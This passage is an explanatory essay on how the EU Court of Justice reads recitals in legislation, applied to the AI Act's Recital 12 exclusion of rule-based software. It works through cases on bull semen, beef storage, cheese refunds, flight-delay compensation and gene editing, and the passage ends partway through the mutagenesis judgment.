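# How the Court of Justice reads recitals that limit a law's scope, and what this means for the definition of AI

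## What recitals are and why one of them matters for AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the Member States' governments, adopted it in 2024. It prohibits a few uses of AI, places detailed duties on those who make or use high-risk systems, and requires disclosure in some other cases. Most of these duties apply only to an "AI system", so a company that wants to know whether the Act covers it must start with the definition of that term in Article 3(1).

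Under that article, an AI system is roughly a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The article contains no exception for ordinary software, but the legislator added a limit in Recital 12. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of every EU law of this kind, where the legislator gives its reasons. Under this one, the notion of an AI system should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations" (text as reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page). Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies.

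Suppose a city's welfare office runs a program that refuses a housing allowance whenever a household's income or savings exceed fixed amounts. The office's own staff wrote all the program's rules. A refused applicant argues that the program takes in data and generates a decision, as Article 3(1) describes, and that the office has ignored the Act's duties for AI that decides on public benefits. The office cites Recital 12 in response. If the judge can rely on the recital, the office has a very strong defence. If she can rely only on the article, she has to decide for herself what "infers" means, and she might find that a program which derives a refusal from an income figure does infer something. The outcome may therefore depend on how she can use the sentence in the recital.

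### Where a recital stands in an EU law

An EU law has a title, a preamble, articles and, where necessary, annexes. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015) sets out this layout. It is the drafting manual that the legal services of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission wrote for their own staff. The preamble begins with citations, short lines that open with "Having regard to" and identify the treaty article that gives the EU its power to act. The recitals follow, after the word "whereas". The articles come next, and the Guide calls them the legislative part of the act. Lawyers call the articles and annexes together the operative provisions.

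EU laws have recitals because Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". Not every legal tradition has this duty. *The Law of Recitals In European Community Legislation* (Klimas and Vaiciukaite, 2008) notes that recitals break the rules of some legislative styles. British statutes normally do without them. According to the Guide, the EU requires a statement of reasons so that the people concerned can see how an institution used its powers, litigants can defend their interests, and the Court of Justice can carry out its review.

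None of those purposes involves stating what the law covers, and the Guide accordingly says that recitals "shall not contain normative provisions or political exhortations". A normative provision lays down a rule. Drafters should omit recitals that give no reasons, with a few exceptions. They should also use non-mandatory language, which is why the word "should" appears so often in recitals.

Rules about coverage belong in the articles. When a law uses a word in a narrower sense than usual, the Guide advises defining the word in an article near the beginning. One of its sample definitions, of "vehicle", excludes farm machinery, public-works vehicles and vehicles that run on rails in the article itself. On that model, the AI Act's drafters could have excluded rule-based software with half a sentence in Article 3(1). They had access to this advice, since the European Parliament's *Joint Handbook*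 for laws that Parliament and Council adopt together reprints the Guide as an annex.

Recital 12 follows the instruction only in part. It first gives reasons for the definition, which the legislator wanted to match the work of international organisations, give legal certainty and leave room for new technology. The next sentence starts with another reason, that the definition should rest on what distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems", but ends with a rule about what the definition covers. A recital that keeps certain things outside a law or one of its terms is a scope-limiting recital.

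The breach of drafting discipline does not directly matter in court. The Guide is written for drafters and contains no instruction for judges to ignore a recital that breaks its rules. The treaties do not settle the matter either. The AI Act is a regulation, and under Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, a regulation is "binding in its entirety". The Court has held that a preamble has no binding legal force, although those words could be read to include it.

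### Why rules end up among the reasons

The drafters have complained about the practice for decades. Jean-Claude Piris, who headed the Council's Legal Service and signed the preface to the first edition of the Guide, cited a study for the British Foreign Office in his 2004 lecture *Is Legislative Drafting an Art or a Science?* (Piris, 2005). In that study, Robin Bellis listed the misuse of recitals among the faults of EU legislation. Bellis found that lawmakers put so much into recitals besides reasons that the recitals had become "almost a third kind of law-making".

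Piris's explanation was that EU law is negotiated. The governments' diplomats help write it, and they bring the habits of international conferences, where an opaque text makes agreement easier. Negotiators sometimes complain, he told his audience, that a draft is too clear. They may then have to choose between a less clear text and no text. Piris did not think this excused unclear drafting. A United Nations resolution can be vague because everyone who has to read it was present when it was made, but a regulation applies directly to citizens who were not.

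Krommendijk and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *How to read EU legislation?* that when Parliament and Council cannot agree on a controversial point, they sometimes compromise by mentioning it only in the recitals. The side that wanted the rule can later point a judge to the wording, and the side that opposed it can reply that recitals are not binding.

The Guide warns that this tactic is risky, because the Court of Justice may read unclear provisions restrictively and reach the opposite result to the one the negotiators had in mind. There can also be a more respectable motive for using a recital. The AI Act's drafters wanted a definition close to the international ones, and an extra exception in Article 3(1) would have made it less similar. A recital let them keep the shared wording and still explain how they understood it. That is a plausible reading of Recital 12, but it doesn't help the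 judge in the welfare case.

### From a national court to Luxembourg

The refused applicant would bring her case in a national court, since national judges apply most EU law. If unsure what Article 3(1) means, the judge can suspend the case and send a question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg under Article 267 TFEU. The Court's answer is called a preliminary ruling. *References for a preliminary ruling* (Bercea, 2023) quotes the Court's description of this procedure as the "keystone" of the EU's judicial system, a dialogue between one court and another.

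A lower court can choose whether to refer a question to the Court of Justice. A court whose decision nobody can appeal must refer it, unless the question is irrelevant to the outcome, the Court has already answered it, or the answer leaves no reasonable doubt. According to Agence Europe, the Court ruled in *Case C-767/23 Remling* (2026) that a court of last instance must always justify a refusal to refer. So if the welfare case reached such a court, the judges would have to either refer the question of what Article 3(1) means or explain why they had not.

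The referring judge frames the question and may suggest an answer, as the Court invites her to do (Petrić 2024). Translators then put the documents into French, the Court's working language (Klages 2025). The parties, the Commission and any Member State may submit written positions. The Court often holds a hearing, and in many cases an Advocate General then delivers an Opinion. Advocates General are members of the Court who do not vote on the judgment. They publicly propose a reasoned solution, usually at more length than the judges do, and the judges are free to reject it. The judges then deliberate in private, and one of them, the Judge-Rapporteur, drafts the judgment. The judges have no deadline, according to the training institute EIPA.

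Since October 2024 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, has handled references in six specific areas, including value added tax, customs and passenger compensation (Judicial Network of the European Union, *News@JNEU*, 2024). Artificial intelligence is not one of them, so a question about Article 3(1) would go to the Court of Justice.

The ruling binds the judge who referred the question. The Court would explain what "infers" means, and she would decide the case by applying that explanation to the welfare office's program. Judges in the other Member States must also follow the Court's reading or refer a new question, so one dispute over a housing allowance could settle the definition of an AI system for the whole Union. An Advocate General's Opinion is not binding, though lawyers often quote it.

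### How the Court reads a provision

British officials' notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* describe the usual steps for interpreting EU law. A reader starts with the words and, if they are clear, usually need not go further. If they are ambiguous, the reader looks for the law's purpose in its recitals, examines the treaty article that authorised the law, or compares the other language versions.

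The Court's own practice is less orderly, since it tends to use several methods at once. Davor Petrić, who teaches EU law at the University of Zagreb, counted the methods it used in 102 references that reached it between mid-2018 and 2020 and contained 135 questions of interpretation (Petrić 2023, in *The Court of Justice of the E.U*). The judges usually gave more than one kind of argument for an answer, so the counts overlap.

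| Argument | What the judges look at | Questions, of 135 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier judgments | What the Court has already held about the same or a similar provision | 112 |
| Context | Neighbouring articles, related laws, higher-ranking law | 111 |
| Purpose | The aims of the provision or of the law | 88 |
| Wording | Ordinary meaning and grammar | 76 |
| Consequences | The practical results of a reading | 41 |
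| Legislator's intention | Wording, context, recitals, drafting documents | 40 |
| Effectiveness | Whether a reading would deprive a provision of useful effect | 22 |

The table has no separate row for recitals, but judges use them when applying the methods it lists. They find a law's purpose or the legislator's intention in the recitals, and they can treat a recital as part of the context because it belongs to the same text as the article in dispute.

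A case about butter shows how this works. In 1969 the Commission allowed Member States to sell surplus butter cheaply to people on welfare. In the German text of its decision, buyers had to present a coupon bearing their name. The French text required only an individualised coupon, which could carry a number instead. Erich Stauder, a welfare recipient in Ulm, objected to revealing his name to a shopkeeper. The Court interpreted the decision in the light of all four language versions that existed at the time, rather than one in isolation, looking for its author's real intention and its aim. It concluded that the decision did not require names.

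The last recital also supported this reading. The committee that reviewed the draft had proposed dropping the name requirement, and in the Court's view the recital showed that the Commission had intended to accept the change. The recital served as context because it was part of the same decision and helped make sense of an article whose translations disagreed. It was also evidence that the Commission was trying to get butter to poor households without more formality than the scheme needed. But it only confirmed a reading that some versions of the article already supported, so the judges did not have to use it against the article's words.

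Comparing language versions is harder today because the EU has 24 official languages. All the texts have equal authority, so a lawyer who relies on the English word "solely" in Recital 12 should expect opponents to cite the other versions.

### Teleological or contextualist?

Many scholars call the Court "teleological", meaning that it interprets laws by their purposes, often giving less weight to the text, and that the purpose it favours tends to be more European integration. Petrić thinks this label is wrong. He argues that it comes from a handful of famous constitutional cases, perhaps a dozen a year at a court that now handles almost a thousand. In ordinary cases, he says, the judges mainly try to fit a provision into the law around it, so he proposes calling the Court "contextualist".

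His figures on purpose partly support him. The judges invoked purposes in about two thirds of the questions, but nearly always purposes that the legislator had written down in an article or a preamble. They relied on a free-standing value, the dignity of work for asylum seekers, only once. The Court can also reject an argument from purpose. In *Constantin Film Verleih* (2020), a film distributor wanted YouTube to hand over the email and IP addresses of users who had uploaded its films. The directive on intellectual property entitled it to their "addresses". Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which referred the case, proposed a broad reading, citing Recital 3 on the effective enforcement of intellectual property. The Court of Justice disagreed because an address in everyday language is a postal address, the drafting documents contained no sign of another meaning, and another paragraph left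 Member States free to grant fuller information.

There are two reasons to be careful with the thesis. First, the label depends a good deal on how one sorts the arguments. Petrić counts earlier judgments as context, yet he concedes that the Court often cites a judgment for what it held about a law's purpose, and he treats a purpose found in a recital as close to context. A defender of the old label could reclassify many of the same passages. Second, his figures on outcomes can be read differently. He classed 64 of the 135 answers as favouring integration, 17 as going against it and 54 as neutral, and stresses that the first group is less than half. Among the answers that were not neutral, though, four in five favoured integration. One of his tests for that group was whether an answer widened the scope of EU law, which is what the refused applicant would be asking for.

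The difference between the labels matters in practice for the welfare office. A teleological court would begin with the AI Act's aims, such as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and might notice that a simple program can wrongly refuse an allowance as easily as a sophisticated one. A contextualist court would read Article 3(1) alongside the rest of the Act and would be inclined to respect a limit that the legislator wrote down. But the recitals seldom all point the same way. In a 2020 case on compensation for crime victims, Advocate General Michal Bobek mocked the game of "choose the recital you like", in which a lawyer can reach any result by picking the right passage. Recital 12 alone leaves room for this, because the sentence just before the exclusion calls for "flexibility to accommodate the rapid technological developments in this field".

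## Bull semen and delayed flights: the rule and its limits

The Court has a rule that restricts this picking and choosing among recitals. It comes from *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), a prosecution over four Swedish cows. Lawyers cite it when an opponent puts too much weight on a preamble. Eleven years later, in a dispute over late flights, the Court drew on a recital to give passengers a right that no article of the regulation expressly contained. Lawyers are likely to cite both cases to a judge deciding how Recital 12 can affect Article 3(1).

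### Four cows in Sweden

Per Olov Hagelgren bought semen from Belgian Blue bulls in Belgium and passed it on to Gunnar Nilsson, and Solweig Arrborn inseminated four of Nilsson's cows with it. Prosecutors charged all three because none of them had the authorisation that Sweden's State Board of Agriculture required. They also brought a charge under Sweden's animal protection rules, which prohibit breeding that is liable to make animals suffer. Belgian Blues carry a gene for muscular hypertrophy, which gives them heavy muscles around comparatively small organs and bones. Their calves are hard to deliver and more often need a Caesarean section. The Swedish authorities regarded the gene as a defect.

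The defendants relied on Article 2 of a 1987 directive on breeding cattle. Under that article, a Member State may not "prohibit, restrict or impede" the use of semen from pure-bred bulls that another Member State has accepted for artificial insemination after a set of standard tests. Belgium had tested and accepted these bulls. The district court in Helsingborg suspended the trial and sent three questions to the Court of Justice, one of them about the preamble. In the fourth recital, the legislator praised artificial insemination but added that "any impairment of the pedigree must be avoided" and that bulls must be free from hereditary defects. The Swedish court asked whether this passage allowed a country to refuse bulls with an undesirable pedigree even when they met every condition in Article 2.

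The Court held that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it "as a ground for derogating from the actual provisions of the act". Derogating from a provision means departing from it in a case that it covers. Article 2 covered the Belgian bulls, so the recital could not exclude them.

The judges gave no reason for the rule and cited no earlier judgment in support. They hardly needed the rule, because they had already decided, in answer to another question, that the EU had fully harmonised the breeding conditions for trade in bull semen. Belgium's assessment of the breed had necessarily taken the muscle gene into account, so Sweden could not reopen the matter by calling the gene a defect or a cause of suffering. The judges also said that the recital did not contradict the article, since the tests were the directive's means of keeping defective bulls out of breeding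 and the recital explained why the tests existed. Sweden could still require a licence from people who handle and use semen, provided that the licence served only to check their qualifications.

Under the judgment, the welfare office in the opening example cannot use Recital 12 as an exception if the word "infers" plainly covers its program. But the judgment is little help where the meaning of the article is in doubt, because the words of the cattle directive were clear.

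### Beef, cheese and the growth of a formula

The idea was older than the Swedish case. In the 1970s the European Community, the EU's predecessor, paid traders to store beef. A general regulation from 1968 limited the aid to meat from animals slaughtered no more than six days earlier. Three later regulations, each for one temporary programme, extended the limit to ten days. A fourth, from 1976, had no article on the time limit, but its German text had a recital, worded like those in the three earlier regulations, stating that it was appropriate to adapt the conditions on timing. The German meat company Casa had put some of its beef into storage after the sixth day, and the authorities wanted it to repay the aid for that beef.

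In *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The recital mentioned a ten-day rule, but the operative text of the 1976 regulation contained none, so the six-day limit applied. The Court also noted that the recital appeared in only one language version. It seems to have been left in by mistake, which makes the case an easy one.

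The next step was a case about Deutsches Milch-Kontor, a German company that exported cheese declared as Gouda to Yugoslavia in January 1990 and collected an export refund, which covered the gap between European and world prices. Five years later the Hamburg customs office demanded the money back because the cheese was for industrial processing. Germany's highest tax court thought a recital might support this demand. According to the recital, the level of refund "is calculated for products intended for direct consumption", which could mean that cheese for processing fell outside the scheme.

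In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), the Court of Justice dealt with the recital in one paragraph. It repeated the rule from *Nilsson*, citing another 1998 judgment, *Manfredi*, alongside it, and added a second limit, that nobody can use a preamble to interpret provisions "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording". Cheese for processing could therefore qualify for a refund if its type and composition matched one of the product codes in the regulation's annex.

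Of the early cases, this one is closest to the welfare office's position, because the recital might have kept a whole class of products out of a scheme. It is still a weak precedent against Recital 12, because Recital 12 names what it excludes, while the cheese recital did not mention cheese for processing. The Commission read the cheese recital as separating real cheese from rinds and waste, with a minimum price to avoid confusion. On that reading, it excluded nothing that mattered in the case.

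A lawyer who loses the argument that a recital creates an exception can still argue that the recital shows what the article means. The 2005 wording rules out this second argument only when the resulting reading "clearly" contradicts the text. By implication, a recital may support a reading that is merely less natural than another.

The Court restated the rule in *IATA and ELFAA* (2006). Two airline associations had challenged Regulation 261/2004, the EU regulation on air passengers, in the High Court in London, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. They complained, among other things, that Recitals 14 and 15 suggest that "extraordinary circumstances" beyond an airline's control, such as bad weather or a decision by air traffic control, excuse the airline for delays as well as cancellations. In the articles, that excuse appears only in Article 5, on cancellation, and not in Article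 6, on delay. The associations argued that this inconsistency left airlines unable to know their duties.

The Court replied that a preamble may explain the content of a law but cannot justify departing from it. The judges conceded that the recitals created some ambiguity about what the legislator had intended, but the two articles were unambiguous and the airlines had to follow them. Airlines therefore could not rely on recital 15 to claim the excuse under the article on delay.

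### Twenty-five hours late from Toronto

Christopher Sturgeon and his family were due to fly home from Toronto to Frankfurt with the German airline Condor on 9 July 2005. After check-in, the departures board showed the flight as cancelled. The family got their luggage back, spent the night in a hotel, checked in again the next day at another airline's counter and landed about 25 hours late. Two Air France passengers, Stefan Böck and Cornelia Lepuschitz, had a similar experience flying from Mexico City to Vienna and arrived 22 hours late. Each passenger claimed €600.

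Article 7 of the regulation sets fixed sums of €250, €400 or €600, depending on distance, which airlines owe "where reference is made to this Article". Article 5, on cancellation, refers to Article 7, but Article 6, on delay, refers only to Articles 8 and 9. Those two articles give passengers meals, phone calls, a hotel room if they have to wait overnight and, after five hours, the choice of a refund. The airlines therefore argued that they owed no compensation, because these flights had been delayed, however badly, and not cancelled.

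In *Sturgeon & Ors* (2009), the Court of Justice agreed with the airlines on the first half of that argument. It rejected the passengers' claim that a delay of this length amounts to a cancellation, holding that cancelled and delayed flights are "two quite distinct categories". A flight that leaves under its original planning is delayed, even if it leaves a day late, and what the departures board shows does not normally determine whether it was delayed or cancelled.

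After refusing to call the flights cancelled, the judges asked whether delayed passengers could still claim compensation as if their flights had been. They acknowledged that the wording does not expressly give them this right. But they noted that a court must also consider a law's context and objectives, and that its operative part is "indissociably linked" to the reasons for it. They then turned to Recital 15, under which extraordinary circumstances exist where an air traffic decision causes "a long delay, an overnight delay, or the cancellation" of a flight. Extraordinary circumstances excuse an airline from paying compensation, which makes sense only if it would otherwise have to pay. So the judges reasoned that the legislator must have linked long delay to the right to compensation.

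The Court found support for the same reading in the first four recitals. They show that the legislator wanted a high level of protection for passengers and named long delay, along with cancellation and denied boarding, as a cause of "serious trouble and inconvenience". The Court also reasoned that provisions giving rights to air passengers should be interpreted broadly. From this it concluded only that one cannot automatically presume that delayed passengers have no right to compensation.

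Having found that compensation was not excluded, the Court used the principle of equal treatment to conclude that it was required. This principle ranks above any regulation and requires the law to treat comparable situations alike unless there is an objective reason for a difference. A court must also, as far as possible, interpret a law so that it remains valid. The judges therefore compared the harm that the two groups of passengers suffer. Both lose time, which cannot be given back, so only money can make up for it. The Court found no objective reason to pay one group and not the other.

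The Court took its threshold for compensating delayed passengers from the rules on cancellation. An airline that cancels at the last minute owes no compensation if it offers a replacement flight that leaves no more than one hour early and arrives less than two hours late. A passenger whose flight is cancelled can therefore lose almost three hours without compensation, but one who loses three hours or more must receive it. The Court applied the same three-hour threshold to delayed passengers, measured at the final destination. It found this consistent with Recital 15 because Article 6 already attaches consequences to some delays of two hours, so the recital's "long delay" had to include delays of three.

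In exchange, the Court extended the airlines' excuse of extraordinary circumstances to delays, citing Recital 15 together with Article 5. It had refused to do this three years earlier, when the airlines asked.

### The objections and the Grand Chamber

Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston had noticed the same inequality but drawn a different conclusion. In her Opinion, she said judges could not derive a right to compensation for delay from this text, because that would require setting a number of hours, which is the legislator's job. She advised the Court to reopen the procedure and hear argument on whether the articles were valid. The drafting history also weakened the passengers' case. When the Commission proposed the regulation in 2001, it explained that, for the time being, airlines should not have to compensate delayed passengers.

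The inference from Recital 15 is the easiest part of the judgment to attack. The recital concerns when an airline has an excuse, but the judges used it as evidence of a duty. Its mention of delay could equally be loose drafting, as the Court's earlier judgment suggests. If the legislature had wanted airlines to pay hundreds of euros to every passenger on a late flight, it would probably have said so in Article 6.

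The airlines challenged the ruling. When the Nelson family brought a claim against Lufthansa over a flight from Lagos that landed more than 24 hours late, the airline argued before a court in Cologne that the Court of Justice had exceeded its jurisdiction. In Britain, the travel group TUI, British Airways, easyJet and the International Air Transport Association asked the aviation regulator to promise not to enforce the ruling, and sued when it refused. Both national courts referred the matter back to the Court of Justice, where it went to the Grand Chamber, the larger formation that hears important cases.

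The airlines and the British government argued that the ruling contradicted the clear wording of the regulation, the legislator's intentions and *IATA and ELFAA*, and that businesses could no longer rely on a text to know their obligations. They also complained about the cost. Several governments and airlines invoked the Montreal Convention, an international treaty that sets its own conditions for damages when a flight is late.

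*Nelson and Others* (2012) confirmed the passengers' right on every point. The Court of Justice found the right compatible with the Montreal Convention because the treaty deals with damage that each passenger has to prove, whereas lost time is an inconvenience that all passengers on a flight suffer identically. On cost, the Court noted figures showing that fewer than 0.15% of flights were late enough, and without a valid excuse, for compensation to be due. It admitted that no provision of the regulation expressly grants the right, then went directly to equal treatment and the calculation of the three hours.

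Recital 15 has almost disappeared from this reasoning. The Grand Chamber cited it only for the airlines' excuse and did not repeat the inference that the legislator had linked delay to compensation. It cited instead the end of Recital 3, where the legislator regretted that too many passengers suffer from late cancellations and long delays. The judges said this "implicitly emphasises" that the two groups suffer equivalent inconvenience, and used it to support the argument from equality they had already made. Jiří Malenovský was Judge-Rapporteur in both cases, so the change is unlikely to be an oversight. After three years of criticism, the Court seems to have preferred to base the right to compensation on equality, a principle that outranks the regulation.

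The Grand Chamber gave thin replies to the objections about wording and intention. It answered the charge that it had disregarded the legislator's intentions by referring back to its own reasoning on equality. It answered the charge of legal uncertainty by saying that airlines could not invoke legal certainty against the requirements of equal treatment, and that everybody had known the three-hour limit since 2009. European Law Blog's *CJEU confirms Sturgeon* (2012) noted that the interpretation had raised some eyebrows, since the regulation does not expressly provide the right. *Compensation for flight delays* (2012), a client briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, was harsher and carried the subtitle "The European Court abandons the rule of law".

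The airlines had also asked that, if they lost, they should not have to pay for delayed flights before the judgment, except to passengers who had already sued. The Court refused, because its interpretation of a provision gives the meaning the provision has had since it entered into force. So if the Court gave Article 3(1) a broad meaning, the welfare office's program would normally count as having been an AI system from the day the relevant duties began to apply.

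### The legislator's answer in 2026

The Commission proposed a reform of the regulation in 2013, and the proposal stayed open for thirteen years. The three-hour limit was one of the main disputes. The governments in the Council wanted airlines to pay only after four or six hours, depending on the distance. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, the Council adopted its position in October 2025, and Parliament insisted on three hours in January 2026. The Council rejected Parliament's amendments, so in March the proposal went to conciliation, where a joint committee of both institutions looks for a compromise.

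Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 15 June 2026. Parliament approved it on 7 July by 646 votes to 12, and the Council followed on 13 July (Euronews, *Air passenger rights reform*, 2026). Passengers keep their compensation for delays of more than three hours, and the sums remain at €250, €400 and €600 (European Parliament, *Air passenger rights*, 2026). The new rules also include a list of extraordinary circumstances. Parliament had wanted a closed list, but the final list is open, in line with the Court's case law. On the day of the deal, the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed compensation rights "clearly set in the legislation" (*EU lawmakers agree to improve air passenger rights*, 2026).

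According to SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026), a guide by a company that pursues claims for passengers, the reform appeared in the Official Journal on 2 October as Regulation (EU) 2026/2202 and entered into force on 22 October. Most of it applies from 23 October 2027, later than the mid-2027 start Euronews had expected. Until then, the rights of a passenger who lands four hours late still depend on the old text as the Court interpreted it.

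The reform does not prove that the Court had understood the legislator correctly. The politicians who voted in 2026 were not those who wrote the regulation in 2004, and passengers had by then been collecting compensation for over sixteen years. Abolishing a familiar right is much harder than declining to create one. The Council's attempt to lengthen the threshold also suggests that many governments never liked the ruling. Had the Court decided the other way in 2009, supporters of compensation would have needed a majority to introduce the right, and they might well not have found one. An interpretation by the Court can therefore settle a law's scope for a very long time, even if the legislator is in theory free to correct it.

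### What counts as contrary to the wording

Defenders of *Sturgeon* can reconcile it with the older cases by distinguishing readings that contradict an article from readings that fill a gap in it. The cattle directive forbade Member States to restrict the semen, so reading the recital to allow restrictions would have contradicted the article. The beef regulation set a limit of six days, so reading it as ten would also have contradicted the text. Article 6 of the passenger regulation, by contrast, does not expressly exclude compensation for delayed passengers. The Court added a right that the text did not mention, and the 2005 formula prohibits only readings that are "clearly contrary" to the words.

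This defence has a technical appeal, but the fixed sums in Article 7 are due only where another article refers to them. Article 6 lists in detail what passengers receive after a given number of hours' delay, and the list does not include compensation. A reader would normally take that omission to be deliberate. The Court itself had called Articles 5 and 6 unambiguous in 2006. On an ordinary reading, then, the judgment did go against the wording. Whether it did so "clearly" depends on how much weight one gives the missing cross-reference.

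A better explanation is that the recital was never strong enough to produce the result alone. In the Swedish, German and cheese cases, one side relied on a recital and the other on the text, and the Court followed the text. The air passengers had both a recital and the principle of equal treatment, which ranks above the regulation. If the regulation treated two comparable groups differently without justification, the alternative to a generous reading was to declare part of it invalid, as the High Court in London suggested in one of its questions in *Nelson*. Stretching Article 6 looks less drastic than that. The recital made this reading easier to justify because the legislator had mentioned delay and compensation together in it.

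The refused applicant could make part of this argument. A household that loses its allowance through a hand-written program loses as much as one that loses it through a model trained on data, yet only the second would have the AI Act's protection if the limit in Recital 12 holds. Unlike the air passengers, however, she would be relying on the principle of equal treatment against a recital. The office would add that equal treatment permits objectively justified differences, and that the legislator justified this one by saying that AI has characteristics simpler software lacks. She would have to show that this reason does not justify the difference.

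Klimas and Vaiciukaite tried to draw firmer rules from the cases in a study published the year before the Court decided the air passengers' case. They concluded that a recital can widen the scope of an ambiguous provision but cannot narrow the scope of an unambiguous one. They added a qualification that matters for definitions: a court can use a recital to determine the nature of a provision, and this may end up narrowing it. Their scheme fits the bull semen and cheese cases well. It fits the air passengers' case only if the articles on delay were ambiguous, and the Court has judged the clarity of those same two articles differently in different years. Under this scheme, a judge applying the AI Act would first ask whether the word "infers" is clear. If it is, Recital 12 cannot narrow it. If it is unclear, the recital may help her decide what kind of system the definition is about.

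The EU law scholar Roberto Baratta wrote in 2014 that the Court in principle gives no effect to recitals drafted as rules, though he accepted that recitals can explain a law's purpose and resolve ambiguities. That principle would weaken the welfare office's case, since the exclusion in Recital 12 is in substance a rule. But the Court is less strict in practice. Recital 15 of the passenger regulation, under which extraordinary circumstances "should be deemed to exist" in certain cases, also reads like a rule, and the Court made considerable use of it. The judges also usually combine several kinds of argument, so a recital that would fail by itself may still count when the law's wording leaves room for it and other arguments support it.

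Other legal systems have faced the same question. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the US Supreme Court interpreted the Second Amendment, which refers to the need for a well regulated militia before it protects the right to keep and bear arms. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a majority of five that such a prefatory clause can resolve an ambiguity in the operative clause but otherwise neither limits nor expands it. The four dissenters thought the militia clause showed the right's purpose and therefore its scope. Scalia's test would produce the same result in the Swedish case and would make the air passengers' case very hard to defend. Treaty law gives preambles more weight. Under Article 31(2) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty's preamble is part of the context in which its terms must be interpreted, together with the rest of the text and the annexes.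 The Court of Justice has used language that fits both approaches. Its statement that a preamble has no binding force is close to Scalia's view, while its description of a law's provisions as "indissociably linked" to the law's reasons is closer to treaty law.

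## Gene editing: a recital that narrowed an exemption

In 2018 the Court of Justice interpreted Recital 17 of Directive 2001/18, the EU's law on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment. This recital resembles Recital 12 of the AI Act much more closely than the one on late flights does, and it begins "This Directive should not apply". It appears to limit what the directive covers, but the Court's Grand Chamber relied on it to bring gene editing under the directive. The Court could do this because one of the articles already contained an exemption, and it used the recital to narrow that exemption.

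### Three ways to change a plant

A mutation is a lasting change in an organism's genes. Mutations arise naturally, for instance when a cell makes a mistake copying its DNA. In random mutagenesis, breeders cause more mutations by treating plants with radiation or chemicals, then grow the results and look for a useful trait, such as sweeter fruit or resistance to a weedkiller. Most of the thousands of mutants are worthless, as Garnett and Beck explain in *EU law and genetic mutations* (2018).

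Transgenesis moves a gene from one species into another, and the two species often cannot interbreed. A scientist can shoot the gene into plant cells with a gene gun or let a soil bacterium carry it in. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) gives the example of the insulin that diabetes patients inject, which comes from microorganisms that carry human genetic sequences.

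Gene editing changes DNA at a place the scientist has chosen. The best-known tool is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. A breeder can use it to switch off a single gene without leaving any foreign DNA behind. The result is a mutation, so specialists also call the method directed mutagenesis. That name caused the legal trouble, because the directive exempts "mutagenesis" but was written eleven years before Charpentier and Doudna described the tool.

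### The farmers' case

In March 2015 the Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight associations brought a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The French rules that implemented the directive did not count mutagenesis as genetic modification. The applicants asked the court to strike down that rule and order a ban on oilseed rape that breeders had made resistant to herbicides by mutagenesis. They feared that weeds would acquire the resistance gene, that farmers would spray more, and that the techniques would cause unwanted mutations elsewhere in the plant. The government replied that these risks came from how farmers grow the crop, and that the new techniques produce mutations much like spontaneous ones.

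The Conseil d'État had no doubts about the oldest methods, which breeders had applied to whole plants (in vivo) for decades without any identified risk. It was unsure about random mutagenesis on plant cells in a laboratory dish (in vitro), and about gene editing. Its doubt about gene editing mostly concerned future crops. All the herbicide-resistant seeds in the EU's common catalogue of crop varieties came from the in vitro method and none from gene editing (Vives-Vallés and Collonnier, 2020, *The Judgment of the CJEU of 25 July 2018 on Mutagenesis*).

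The French judges sent the Court of Justice four questions. In the last, they asked whether an exemption for all mutagenesis would be valid under the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a possible danger before science has fully established the risk. Article 191(2) TFEU makes the principle a basis of EU environmental policy, so it ranks above any directive.

### What the directive's text contained

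Article 2(2) defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been changed "in a way that does not occur naturally" through mating or natural recombination. Annex I A gives examples of techniques that produce GMOs, mostly forms of transgenesis, and a closed list of techniques that do not, such as in vitro fertilisation.

Under Article 3(1), the directive "shall not apply" to organisms obtained through the techniques listed in Annex I B. The first item in that list is simply "mutagenesis". The annex's only condition is that the technique must not involve recombinant nucleic acid molecules (genetic material recombined in a laboratory) or GMOs made by techniques outside the list. It sets no condition on a technique's age or safety.

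Such a condition appears only in Recital 17. Under it, the directive should leave out organisms from certain techniques, provided that the techniques are in conventional use for several applications and have "a long safety record". In 2001 hardly anyone needed to ask whether the annex and the recital differed, because mutagenesis meant radiation and chemicals, and breeders had long experience with both.

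### The Court's answer

The Grand Chamber ruled on 25 July 2018 in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2018), which lawyers know as *Confédération paysanne*. It first considered the definition of a GMO. Mutagenesis alters genetic material using chemicals, radiation or genetic engineering, none of which is natural mating or recombination. The examples in Annex I A omit mutagenesis, but the words "inter alia" show that the list is open. Mutagenesis is also missing from the closed list of techniques that do not produce GMOs, and Annex I B lists it as a technique of genetic modification. So every plant produced by mutagenesis is a GMO, including the older varieties that farmers had grown for decades.

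The Court first held that it had to read the exemption strictly, because the exemption departs from the general rule that GMOs are subject to the directive's duties. In case of doubt, the general rule therefore applies. The Court took this principle "by analogy" from a judgment of the same year against Poland over logging in the Białowieża Forest, which concerned how far a government may depart from EU rules on protected habitats.

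The judges then applied this principle to the annex. It refers to mutagenesis "generally", they reasoned, and so gives no conclusive guidance on which types the legislator wanted to exempt. They found that guidance in the context, specifically in Recital 17, where they said the legislator had set out the "conditions" for leaving certain GMOs outside the directive. The scope of the exemption therefore had to follow from the recital.

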